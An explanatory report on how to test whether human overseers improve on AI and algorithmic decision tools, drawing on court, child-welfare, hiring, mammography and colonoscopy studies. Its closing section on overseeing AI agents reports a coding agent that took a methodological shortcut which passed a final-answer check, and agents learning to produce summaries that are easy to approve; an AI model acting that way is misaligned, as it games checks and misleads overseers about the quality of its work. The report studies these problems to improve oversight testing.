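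In September 2024, about 2,000 new participants each tried five arrangements. The table compares their accuracy with figures from the first stage. Four of those figures are predictions, and the one in the third row is the accuracy the first-stage participants achieved under the same arrangement. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time.

| Arrangement | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
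| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

A tester who tried only the third arrangement would have found that people with the final say did slightly worse than the AI alone, and might have given up on oversight. In the last arrangement, the same people improved on the AI's result by 1.6 percentage points. The improvement came from selecting which cases went to people, and showing them the AI's probability in those cases added almost nothing.

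Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result, but the predicted differences between arrangements were less reliable. The first-stage results implied that seeing the AI's probability would raise people's accuracy by 6.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.5. In a joint test, the second-stage results also differed from the first-stage figures by more than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.010), partly because the new participants did slightly worse than the first ones under an identical arrangement. With a curve estimated from the new participants, the same test found no clear discrepancy (*p* = 0.17).

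The rest of the discrepancy probably comes from the method's main assumption, that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Under this assumption, someone who sees 0.7 does equally well whether the AI gave exactly 0.7 or the figure is an average of cases at 0.5 and 0.9. This can fail when the same cases are easy for both people and the AI. As an extreme example, suppose a person has exactly the same information as the AI. If the AI gave every case 0.5, the person can only guess and is right half of the time. But if 0.5 is the average of cases the AI put at 0 and cases it put at 1, the person can tell them apart and is always right. Agarwal and colleagues found that statements on which the AI's predictions were confident were slightly easier for people too, which probably explains why people without the AI did better than predicted.

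If the assumption holds well enough, a designer can also estimate the effect of a new AI without recruiting anyone. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, with access to web search. The new model alone was right 86.4% of the time. People who saw its probabilities and judged every statement themselves would be right only 83.0% of the time, according to the calculation. The best division of labour would give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, and reach 86.7%, barely better than the AI alone. Nobody has tested these predictions on people. The official labels are also imperfect, which matters at this level of accuracy. The researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

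The calculations count all errors equally, but a designer can use another measure of success, such as one that gives extra weight to missed errors, if the same assumption holds for it. A more serious limit is that the method predicts only the effects of changing what people see and which cases they get. Changes to the people or how they work, such as training, feedback or a requirement to answer first, could each alter the curve. To account for such changes, a tester can combine the two approaches by measuring *V* separately for, say, trained and untrained overseers in a factorial experiment, then calculating the best division of cases for each group.

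The fact-checking data also suggest that such training might help fact-checkers by making them less confident in their own judgement. In an unplanned further analysis, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that perfect use of the available information would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting people's overconfidence would have achieved 1.7 of those points, and correcting the weight they gave the AI's probability only 0.1. The professional radiologists in the earlier X-ray experiment judged their own information fairly well but gave the AI's too little weight, so training them to doubt themselves would miss their main mistake.

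## Trials and natural experiments in working institutions

In the laboratory experiments, researchers scored people's decisions against known answers. A working court has no such answers for many of its cases. If a judge releases someone before trial, the court finds out whether that person commits a new offence, but if the judge detains them, nobody learns what they would have done if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem* because the decisions determine which cases get an outcome (a "label").

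Leaving out the detained people does not solve the problem. If a risk score leads judges to detain more people, offences before trial will probably fall. Counting only those offences would make the score look successful, even if most of the extra detentions were unnecessary.

### Scoring decisions without seeing every outcome

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues set out a way round this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). In each case, chance determines whether the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation. The judge makes the decision either way, so a court can run the trial even where the law requires a human to decide.

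A court can count both its correct and its mistaken releases, because it can see which released people go on to offend. It knows how many people it detained, but not how many of them would have offended if released, so it cannot tell how many detentions were justified and how many were needless.

Because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, the share of people who would not offend if released is the same in both arms of the trial, apart from random variation. Each of those people ends up as either a correct release or a needless detention. Write *c* for the share of correct releases and *n* for the share of needless detentions, with a subscript 1 for the arm with the recommendation and 0 for the arm without it. Then

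$$c_1 + n_1 = c_0 + n_0, \quad\text{so}\quad n_1 - n_0 = -(c_1 - c_0)$$

A rise in correct releases therefore equals the fall in needless detentions, even though nobody can observe whether a particular detention was needless. Likewise, among people who would offend, a fall in mistaken releases equals the rise in justified detentions. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 cases in each arm.

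| | Without recommendation | With recommendation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct releases | 600 | 620 | +20 |
| Mistaken releases | 150 | 140 | −10 |
| All detentions | 250 | 240 | −10 |
| Needless detentions | unknown | unknown | −20 |
| Justified detentions | unknown | unknown | +10 |

The recommendation prevents 30 errors, made up of 10 mistaken releases and 20 needless detentions, but the number of errors that remain is unknown. Without the recommendation there could be between 20 and 250 needless detentions, and so between 170 and 400 errors in total. The reduction is 30 errors wherever the true total falls in that range.

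If a needless detention does ℓ times as much harm as a mistaken release, the change in harm is the change in mistaken releases minus ℓ times the change in correct releases. Here that is −10 − 20ℓ, so the recommendation reduces harm whatever the value of ℓ. If it had led to 20 more correct releases but also 10 more mistaken ones, it would reduce harm only if a needless detention did more than half as much harm as a mistaken release.

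These calculations do not account for chance, which matters a great deal in a trial this size. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 94 fewer errors to 34 more. A simple comparison would need roughly 9,400 cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 30 errors per 1,000 cases.

The argument depends on two conditions besides random assignment. First, the recommendation must affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if people behaved differently because they had heard their own score. Second, seeing a recommendation in one case must not change the judge's decisions in later cases. A judge who learned from the scores and applied that learning to every case would make the two arms more alike, and the trial would underestimate the effect.

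### The pretrial trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judicial officer (called a "judge" here) either releases the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or sets cash bail. Some people pay the bail and go home, so setting it does not always lead to detention.

The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail. The researchers analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and described the results as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final findings. The table compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations.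 The researchers could also calculate the recommendations for cases where the judge did not see them.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in about 76% of cases, compared with 70% for those who did not. Judges set cash bail at about the same rate in both arms, roughly a quarter of cases. The recommendation therefore had more effect on which defendants were given cash bail than on how many were.

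These changes did not clearly make the decisions more accurate. When the researchers counted a new crime as the bad outcome, they found no statistically significant change in total errors, mistaken releases or needless bail, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white people. They call the estimates relatively precise, but a trial of this size could still miss an improvement of a few percentage points. They also found no clear evidence that seeing the recommendation helped judges override it in the right cases.

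The researchers also looked at which cases judges should see the recommendation in. The best rule they found would show it only for people with relatively high risk scores and a warning of violence. This would reduce the error rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### Why the algorithm alone can only be bounded

The PSA's errors are harder to estimate because it never decided anyone's bail on its own in the trial. In 943 cases, the judge did not see its recommendation. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 659 of these, so both were right or wrong together and the comparison between them is unaffected. In another 195, the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge released the person, and the court learned what that person did. In the remaining 89, the PSA recommended release but the judge set cash bail, so nobody knows how the person would have behaved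 on a signature bond.

Suppose that 50 of the 195 people committed a new crime. The PSA would have avoided those 50 errors but set bail needlessly for the other 145, making 95 more errors than the judge. If none of the 89 people would have offended, the PSA was right about all of them, and its total falls to six more errors than the judge's. If all 89 would have offended, its total rises to 184 more. The true difference must lie between these *bounds*. In this example the PSA does worse than the judge even on the most favourable assumption, so bounds can sometimes show which of the two makes fewer errors.

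The second arm narrows the range. Judges who saw the recommendation released more of the people the PSA would have released, so the court learned how more of them behaved. Because of randomisation, the people the PSA would have released are comparable across the two arms.

With the real outcomes, the bounds showed that the PSA alone would have set needless bail substantially more often than the judge, with no clear difference in mistaken releases. For new crimes, the data clearly favoured the judge if needless bail was at least 1.78 times as harmful as a mistaken release. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. In an earlier and longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) put this threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and only 0.35 for new violent crimes. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio they tested, from 0.01 to 100.

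Part of the PSA's problem may be that its threshold for recommending cash bail is too low. It recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, while the judge set it in a quarter. A higher threshold would have produced fewer needless bail recommendations, even with the same risk scores.

The same method can test an algorithm that played no part in the trial, as long as the algorithm can produce a decision for each case. The researchers gave Llama3, an openly available language model, the information that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. They told it to weigh the danger of unnecessary incarceration against the risks of release. Like the PSA, Llama3 would have set needless bail substantially more often than the judge, and its rate of mistaken releases did not clearly differ from the judge's. Llama3 is far behind the best models of 2026, so this result is weak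 evidence of how they would perform. But a court could test a newer model on the same 1,891 cases without running another trial.

The trial's randomised comparison is between judges who saw the PSA's recommendation and judges who decided alone, so it tests whether the recommendation helps judges. It found no clear benefit. The trial gives only bounds on whether judges improve on the PSA. These suggest that judges who saw the recommendations set needless bail less often than the PSA would have by itself. The judges were useful overseers in that respect, but judges who never saw the recommendations did about as well.

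### Why crime and jail time did not change

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final results, which cover all the cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. The recommendation had a modest effect on decisions. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. Most of the difference came from judges who saw the score setting bail of $500 or less more often.

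New crimes followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons. The PSA may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also do little to change behaviour. They estimate that the judge's decision changes whether a person offends for only about 5% of those arrested.

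The second explanation shows why a trial should measure decisions as well as their consequences. Suppose the recommendation changes the decision in six cases out of 100, and bail changes the behaviour of 5% of the people in those cases. Only about three people in 1,000 would then behave differently, which is far too few for this trial to detect, so decisions could become more accurate without any visible effect on crime.

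It also exposes a weakness in how the method defines a correct decision. The method counts bail as correct if the person would have offended on a signature bond, even if they would also have offended on bail, in which case bail prevented nothing. A definition that also considered behaviour under bail would be closer to measuring harm, but Ben-Michael and colleagues note that it requires stronger assumptions.

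According to the final summary, prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the PSA whenever the judge did. A lawyer could have told a client about a high score, which might have changed the client's behaviour. The method assumes that this did not happen. Lawyers could also have used the score in argument, but this matters less because it would have affected the client only through the judge's decision.

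The modest effect on decisions is typical of such tools. *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence about when this makes decisions better or worse. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* also reports that judges frequently ignore the tools, which have therefore done little to reduce cash bail and detention.

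### What a fault can reveal

The judges in Dane County saw recommendations that the PSA had calculated as intended. The software fault in Allegheny County shows how staff responded when a tool malfunctioned. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could treat a family with a long history of welfare involvement as having none. Some inputs also changed for ordinary reasons, such as the person identified as the perpetrator turning out to be someone else.

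The researchers recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with what the hotline workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some errors were large enough to add or remove a "mandatory" investigation label. Workers followed the mistaken labels more than half of the time, but less often than they followed "mandatory" labels overall.

A planned trial could hardly have produced this evidence, because no county should knowingly show its staff wrong scores about children who may be in danger and let the resulting decisions take effect. In Allegheny County, the errors were real, the workers did not expect a test, and their decisions took effect.

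The fault in Allegheny County also let researchers identify errors without waiting for outcomes, because they could compare each displayed score with the one the model should have produced. They still didn't know the right answer to each case. In the Dane County trial, there is no way to tell whether a recommendation of bail was wrong for a particular person.

The fault did not affect families at random, which weakens the evidence. A query that wrongly returned zero could distort a family's score only if the true figure was not zero, so families with longer records were more exposed. Workers may have investigated these families because the call or the file was alarming, without noticing that the score was wrong. This would protect the child just as well, but nobody would report the fault.

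Human mistakes can create similar tests. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. A test with errors in only one direction would not have shown this difference.

Regulators cannot schedule the faults that make these natural experiments possible, and an organisation that has one may prefer to keep quiet. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such problems are not uncommon, but that the county was unusually open about its own. Researchers also need a record of what the screen displayed and enough data to recalculate what it should have displayed.

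### Recruiters, an algorithm and both together

Another kind of natural experiment arises when staff can choose whether to use a tool. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has shown them 100 recommended candidates when they start work on each vacancy. They can look through the list before searching for others, or skip it.

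The study covers 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Its measure of gender balance divides the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men who were selected, so 1 means parity and a lower figure means women were under-represented. Kaya and Bogers measured the algorithm alone by taking as many candidates from the top of its list as the recruiter contacted. The ratios in the table are averages over the 27 months.

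| Source of the candidates | Jobs | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list, all contacts | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| – contacts from the list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| – contacts from their own later search | 37,070 | 0.876 |

The study is unusual in covering both baselines. Recruiters who looked at the list chose a more balanced set of people than the algorithm would have, so oversight worked on this measure. The comparison is fairly strong because it uses the same jobs for both. In those jobs, the top of the algorithm's list had a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters picked from the list had a ratio of 0.791.

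The evidence that the algorithm helped the recruiters is weaker. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts", because its ratio was higher than that of recruiters working alone. But recruiters decided whether to look at the list partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed. The main ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, so a vacancy for a carpenter will usually produce a low figure and one for a medical secretary a high one. If recruiters skipped the list more often for jobs in male-dominated trades, that alone could explain the gap. The size of the gap is also unclear, because it is given as 0.063 in the paper's text but the reported averages differ by 0.041.

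Jobindex could settle the question by randomly hiding the list for some jobs. A comparison within each occupation would also help but would not remove every difference between the jobs recruiters chose to handle alone and the rest.

It is unclear why recruiters improved the balance, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention helps. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio was 0.687 for the CVs they saw in the search results, 0.693 for those they opened and 0.813 for the people they contacted. The algorithm may have learned its bias from older decisions, made when recruiters could still see names and photos.

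The study cannot show whether the more balanced selections were also better matches, because Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired. About 15% of the people contacted responded positively and 71% did not respond at all. Jobs with a better gender balance had very slightly higher rates of positive response, so there is no sign that balance reduced candidates' interest.

### Changing how much human reading is required

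A trial can also test how much human work a system needs. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,915 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the AI sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read those at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk. The AI also helped them interpret the images. About 90% of scans went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

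*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported arm and 5.0 in the arm without AI, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI, and false alarms did not significantly increase.

A higher detection rate does not by itself show that screening has improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Researchers therefore also count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Counting them partly solves the problem of unseen outcomes. A court never learns how a detained person would have behaved if released, but doctors may diagnose a missed cancer within a couple of years.

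In results published in The Lancet in January 2026, interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both arms, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also reports. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.8 without it. With so few cases, it is hard to distinguish a 12% reduction from chance, even in a trial of 106,000 women.

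The trial tested for *non-inferiority*, meaning whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design suits a health service that wants to save radiologists' time without putting women at greater risk, but it was not meant to prove a reduction. The result for interval cancers supports the AI-assisted method as a safe replacement for standard reading, but does not establish that the method prevents these cancers.

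The researchers also checked safety before the trial was complete. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, with false alarms in 1.5% of women in each arm. The difference in detection was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.052), and the researchers presented the result as evidence that detection had not fallen. An agency that reduces human review can plan a similar check so that it can stop early if the change is doing harm.

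MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it is evidence about the AI as an aid and about how many readers are necessary. It cannot show how much the remaining radiologists contributed, because it had no arm in which the AI decided alone. It also cannot separate the effect of using fewer readers from the effect of giving them AI help, because it changed both at once.

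ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, comes closer to testing oversight. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and an AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), while the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The radiologist may therefore have added a little to what the AI found. But the "AI alone" figure also involved people, because scans that the AI flagged went to a consensus conference before anyone recalled the patient.

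Neither result shows how often a radiologist catches a cancer in a scan that the AI has wrongly rated as low risk. This matters most when only one person reads such a scan, as in MASAI. To find out, researchers could count the cancers that single readers found in low-risk scans and the interval cancers that later appeared in the same group.

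## Whether test results carry over to practice

Suppose a benefits office tests its oversight for a month and finds that caseworkers remove more of the algorithm's errors than they add. A legislature then allows every office in the country to use the algorithm if a caseworker oversees it. The test supports this rule only if it has *external validity*, meaning that its result holds where people will use the system. That depends on five premises:

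- overseers elsewhere have similar skills and aims;
- they see similar cases, and the algorithm errs in similar ways and about as often;
- they have a similar workload and similar incentives;
- the system stays the same, and so do the overseers' habits and skills;
- overseers behave the same way when nobody is watching.

Test conditions never match practice exactly, but a tester can sometimes correct for a difference. Suppose half of the errors in the test were obvious and half were subtle, and caseworkers caught 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. If only a tenth of the errors in another office are obvious, the same caseworkers would catch 36% there (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30%). A difference in how often errors occur is harder to correct for, because people become less ready to report an error when errors are rare.

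### Practitioners' skills and aims

The evidence is mixed on whether lay people's results carry over to practitioners. In Aranzazu Viñas's experiments, doctors were no better than lay people at spotting an AI's errors, but in the mammogram study, experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions.

A user's experience can also affect whether an AI helps at all. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. An AI marked suspected polyps on the screen. With its help, inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. The figure for experienced endoscopists went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital that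 tested the AI only with trainees might wrongly expect the same improvement from its senior doctors.

Practitioners may also want something different from what the test rewards. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores when they sentenced people for non-violent felonies, so that low-risk offenders could avoid jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative to incarceration. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, so the scores did influence judges. But the tool tended to rate young defendants as high-risk, while judges were lenient with them because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The incarceration rate of young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to that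 of older ones, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the paper's published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again find no detectable gain in public safety and suggest that judges were pursuing other goals. Laboratory participants paid for accurate predictions have no reason to be lenient with young defendants, so an experiment of that kind would have missed the judges' leniency or counted it as errors.

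Virginia's tool for sex offenders shows how judges' incentives can matter. It could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences became shorter overall after the courts adopted it. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more if someone they release commits another crime than if they lock up someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac tentatively suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. That pressure would be difficult to create in a laboratory.

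### Changes after the test ends

When Kentucky first made risk assessments mandatory, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that rise had disappeared. Stevenson, who did the research, told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways". An evaluation in the first months would have found an effect more than twice as large as the one that remained. In Virginia, too, judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

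Researchers who study automation usually warn of the opposite change, in which people check a machine less as they get used to it. Testers therefore can't assume that reliance will rise or that it will fall. Declining reliance also doesn't prove that oversight is failing. Kentucky's judges may have learned to ignore a poor tool or slipped back into bad habits, and it is impossible to tell which from release rates alone.

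Overseers may also lose the skills they need to catch a machine's mistakes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared how often the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in unaided examinations during roughly the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction.

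| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who are used to the AI's help become less motivated and less focused without it.

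Whether the AI appears to help depends on the baseline. In the later period, the share of examinations in which endoscopists found adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher with the AI than without it. But the share with the AI was still 3.1 points lower than the unaided share before the AI arrived, though this difference could be due to chance. If the endoscopists had lost skill, a randomised trial among people already used to an AI would overstate the AI's benefit, because the unaided group would have become worse at the task. Budzyń and colleagues think this may have happened in some earlier trials.

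However, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that a heavier workload might explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.

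Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group. The earlier and later patients also differed in ways that the statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for. The lower rate even with the AI on could reflect a change in patients or workload, or a general loss of skill.

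The Norwegian trial included a third phase, in which the same endoscopists worked without the AI again. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 27.2% of examinations, compared with 28.3% at the start. The confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial loss. Inexperienced endoscopists found one in 36.3% of examinations, up from 31.9%, but the adjusted analysis showed no clear change. They had also gained about 17 months of practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

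Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. That would help little in a hospital whose overseers use an AI every week, since they would be in the same position as the Polish endoscopists. A better test would randomly assign endoscopists to start using the AI at different times and measure their unaided performance at regular intervals. A change in patients or workload would then affect both those who had started and those who had not.

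The system can also change. Gaube and colleagues mention model drift, in which a system's performance changes over time, and the shrinking time between development and use. Even an improvement can invalidate a test result, because it leaves the overseer fewer errors to correct. A test report should therefore state the system's version and error rate, and a change in either is a reason to test again.

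Finally, people may be more careful when they know someone is measuring their work. The Norwegian endoscopists had agreed to a study of their performance, while the Polish researchers collected their data from records afterwards. Extra effort could have hidden a loss of skill in Norway, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Tests that plant disguised errors avoid this problem.

### Experiments that don't define an error

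Some experiments cannot support strong conclusions even about their own participants. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame poor decisions on bias only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. They examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, and 39 of them concluded that people's decisions were flawed. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment.

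Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment. Participants decide whether to book each of 20 flights. They see the flight's details, an AI's prediction of whether it will be late, and a percentage described as the AI's confidence. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time and that they lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. Some participants also see an explanation of the prediction, and they follow wrong predictions more often than participants who don't see one. The imaginary researchers conclude that explanations make people rely too much on AI.

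But the participants don't know how common delays are. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 5% of flights are late, only 40 of the 230 warnings it gives in 1,000 flights are correct, so booking is the better choice despite a warning. If half of all flights are late, 400 of 500 warnings are correct, and turning the flight down is the better choice. The confidence figure could resolve this, but participants can't tell whether it refers to this particular prediction or to flights of this kind in general. Two participants could both reason well and still make opposite choices because they made different assumptions.

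The simplest repair is to make the percentage the probability that this prediction is right, given the prediction and the flight's details, and to tell participants so. Suppose the AI predicts with 70% confidence that a flight will be punctual. Booking it costs 15 cents on average and turning it down costs 35 cents, so participants should book. The flight will still be late three times in ten, and the original analysis would count those bookings as wrongly following the AI, although a perfect decision-maker would have made them too. Researchers should instead compare participants' scores with the best score anyone could achieve with the same information and payoffs.

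They can also ask participants how likely a delay is, to find out where the reasoning goes wrong, since different mistakes need different remedies. Someone who answers 30% but refuses to book has misjudged the payoffs, while someone who answers 70% has misunderstood the prediction.

The criticism limits what experiments can show about *why* people do badly, but it does not change the number of errors in their final decisions. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers knew only that it was right most of the time, so it is hard to say which of their judgements were unreasonable. They still did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Real overseers often lack the same information, so an underspecified experiment may predict their results quite well. But an agency that sees a poor result should try giving overseers the missing information before concluding that they cannot do the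 job.

### Overseeing an AI agent

Most of the tests so far involve a system that gives one output for each case. An AI *agent* receives a goal, makes a plan and carries it out in many steps, using tools such as web browsers, files and code, so its overseer has to review a whole process. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes this kind of review in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing whether coding agents could carry out ordinary research tasks by methods that scientists would accept.

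In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer was accurate enough to pass, but a less typical fly would have given a wrong answer. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they audited the agent's steps afterwards.

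Such audits can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

Monitoring an agent while it works adds time pressure, so an overseer needs signs of trouble that are quick to read. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked a graph of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. But the graph could not reveal every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

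Overseers can also steer an agent by giving it instructions and limits before it starts. The laboratory team debated how much detail to include. With brief instructions, the agent had to choose more of the method itself, and in one small experiment it did slightly worse. Detailed instructions made the agent more expensive to run, and they could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that success was weak evidence of the agent's ability. A test that scores overseers by counting their interventions would undervalue good instructions, which may prevent errors that the overseer would otherwise have to catch.

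These observations come from one team of specialists who designed the tasks and knew what a sound method looked like. They show what kinds of error a check of the final answer can miss, but not how often overseers miss them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires. Agents ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention (approval fatigue). People also do less of the work themselves, so they lose practice and no longer know enough about what is happening to step in. If developers then train the agent on people's approvals, a tired overseer who approves any fluent summary teaches it to produce summaries that are easy to approve, which makes the next overseer's job even harder.

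Much of the evidence for this argument comes from older forms of automation, from people who use AI to write, and from programmers' accounts of their own experience. The conflicting colonoscopy studies show why it is risky to assume that skills will decline in a new setting. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas a person overseeing an agent must authorise its actions and keep track of a changing plan. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but only a study that follows overseers over time can show whether they adapt.

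### Which tests still work for agents

A test that scored only final answers would have passed the agent that used one fly, along with any overseer who approved its work without reading it. Testers therefore need a ground truth for the method as well as the answer, which means experts have to decide in advance which steps matter and which alternative methods are acceptable.

Testers can still use planted errors if they put them in the agent's steps. A tester can record a correct run, change one step and carry the consequences through to the end. Some overseers then review the correct version and others the altered one, which gives both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Everyone who reviews a given version sees the same steps, whereas a live agent may take a different path each time. But a recording cannot respond to an overseer who redirects the agent, so tests of steering and live intervention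 need a running agent in a copy of the real environment, where its mistakes do no damage.

The results should cover an agent's whole runs as well as single steps. If an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious error, about 39% of runs will contain at least one. An overseer who catches and corrects 90% of these errors reduces that figure to about 5%. But if the overseer also wrongly stops the agent at 2% of correct steps, each run will have about one needless interruption on average, so a false-alarm rate that is tolerable for single outputs may make an agent almost useless.

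Randomised comparisons still work, but testers should assign whole tasks or overseers to each arrangement, because an early instruction can change every later step. The method that predicted fact-checkers' accuracy from the probability they saw beside each statement is harder to adapt, because no single probability sums up what an overseer sees during a long run.

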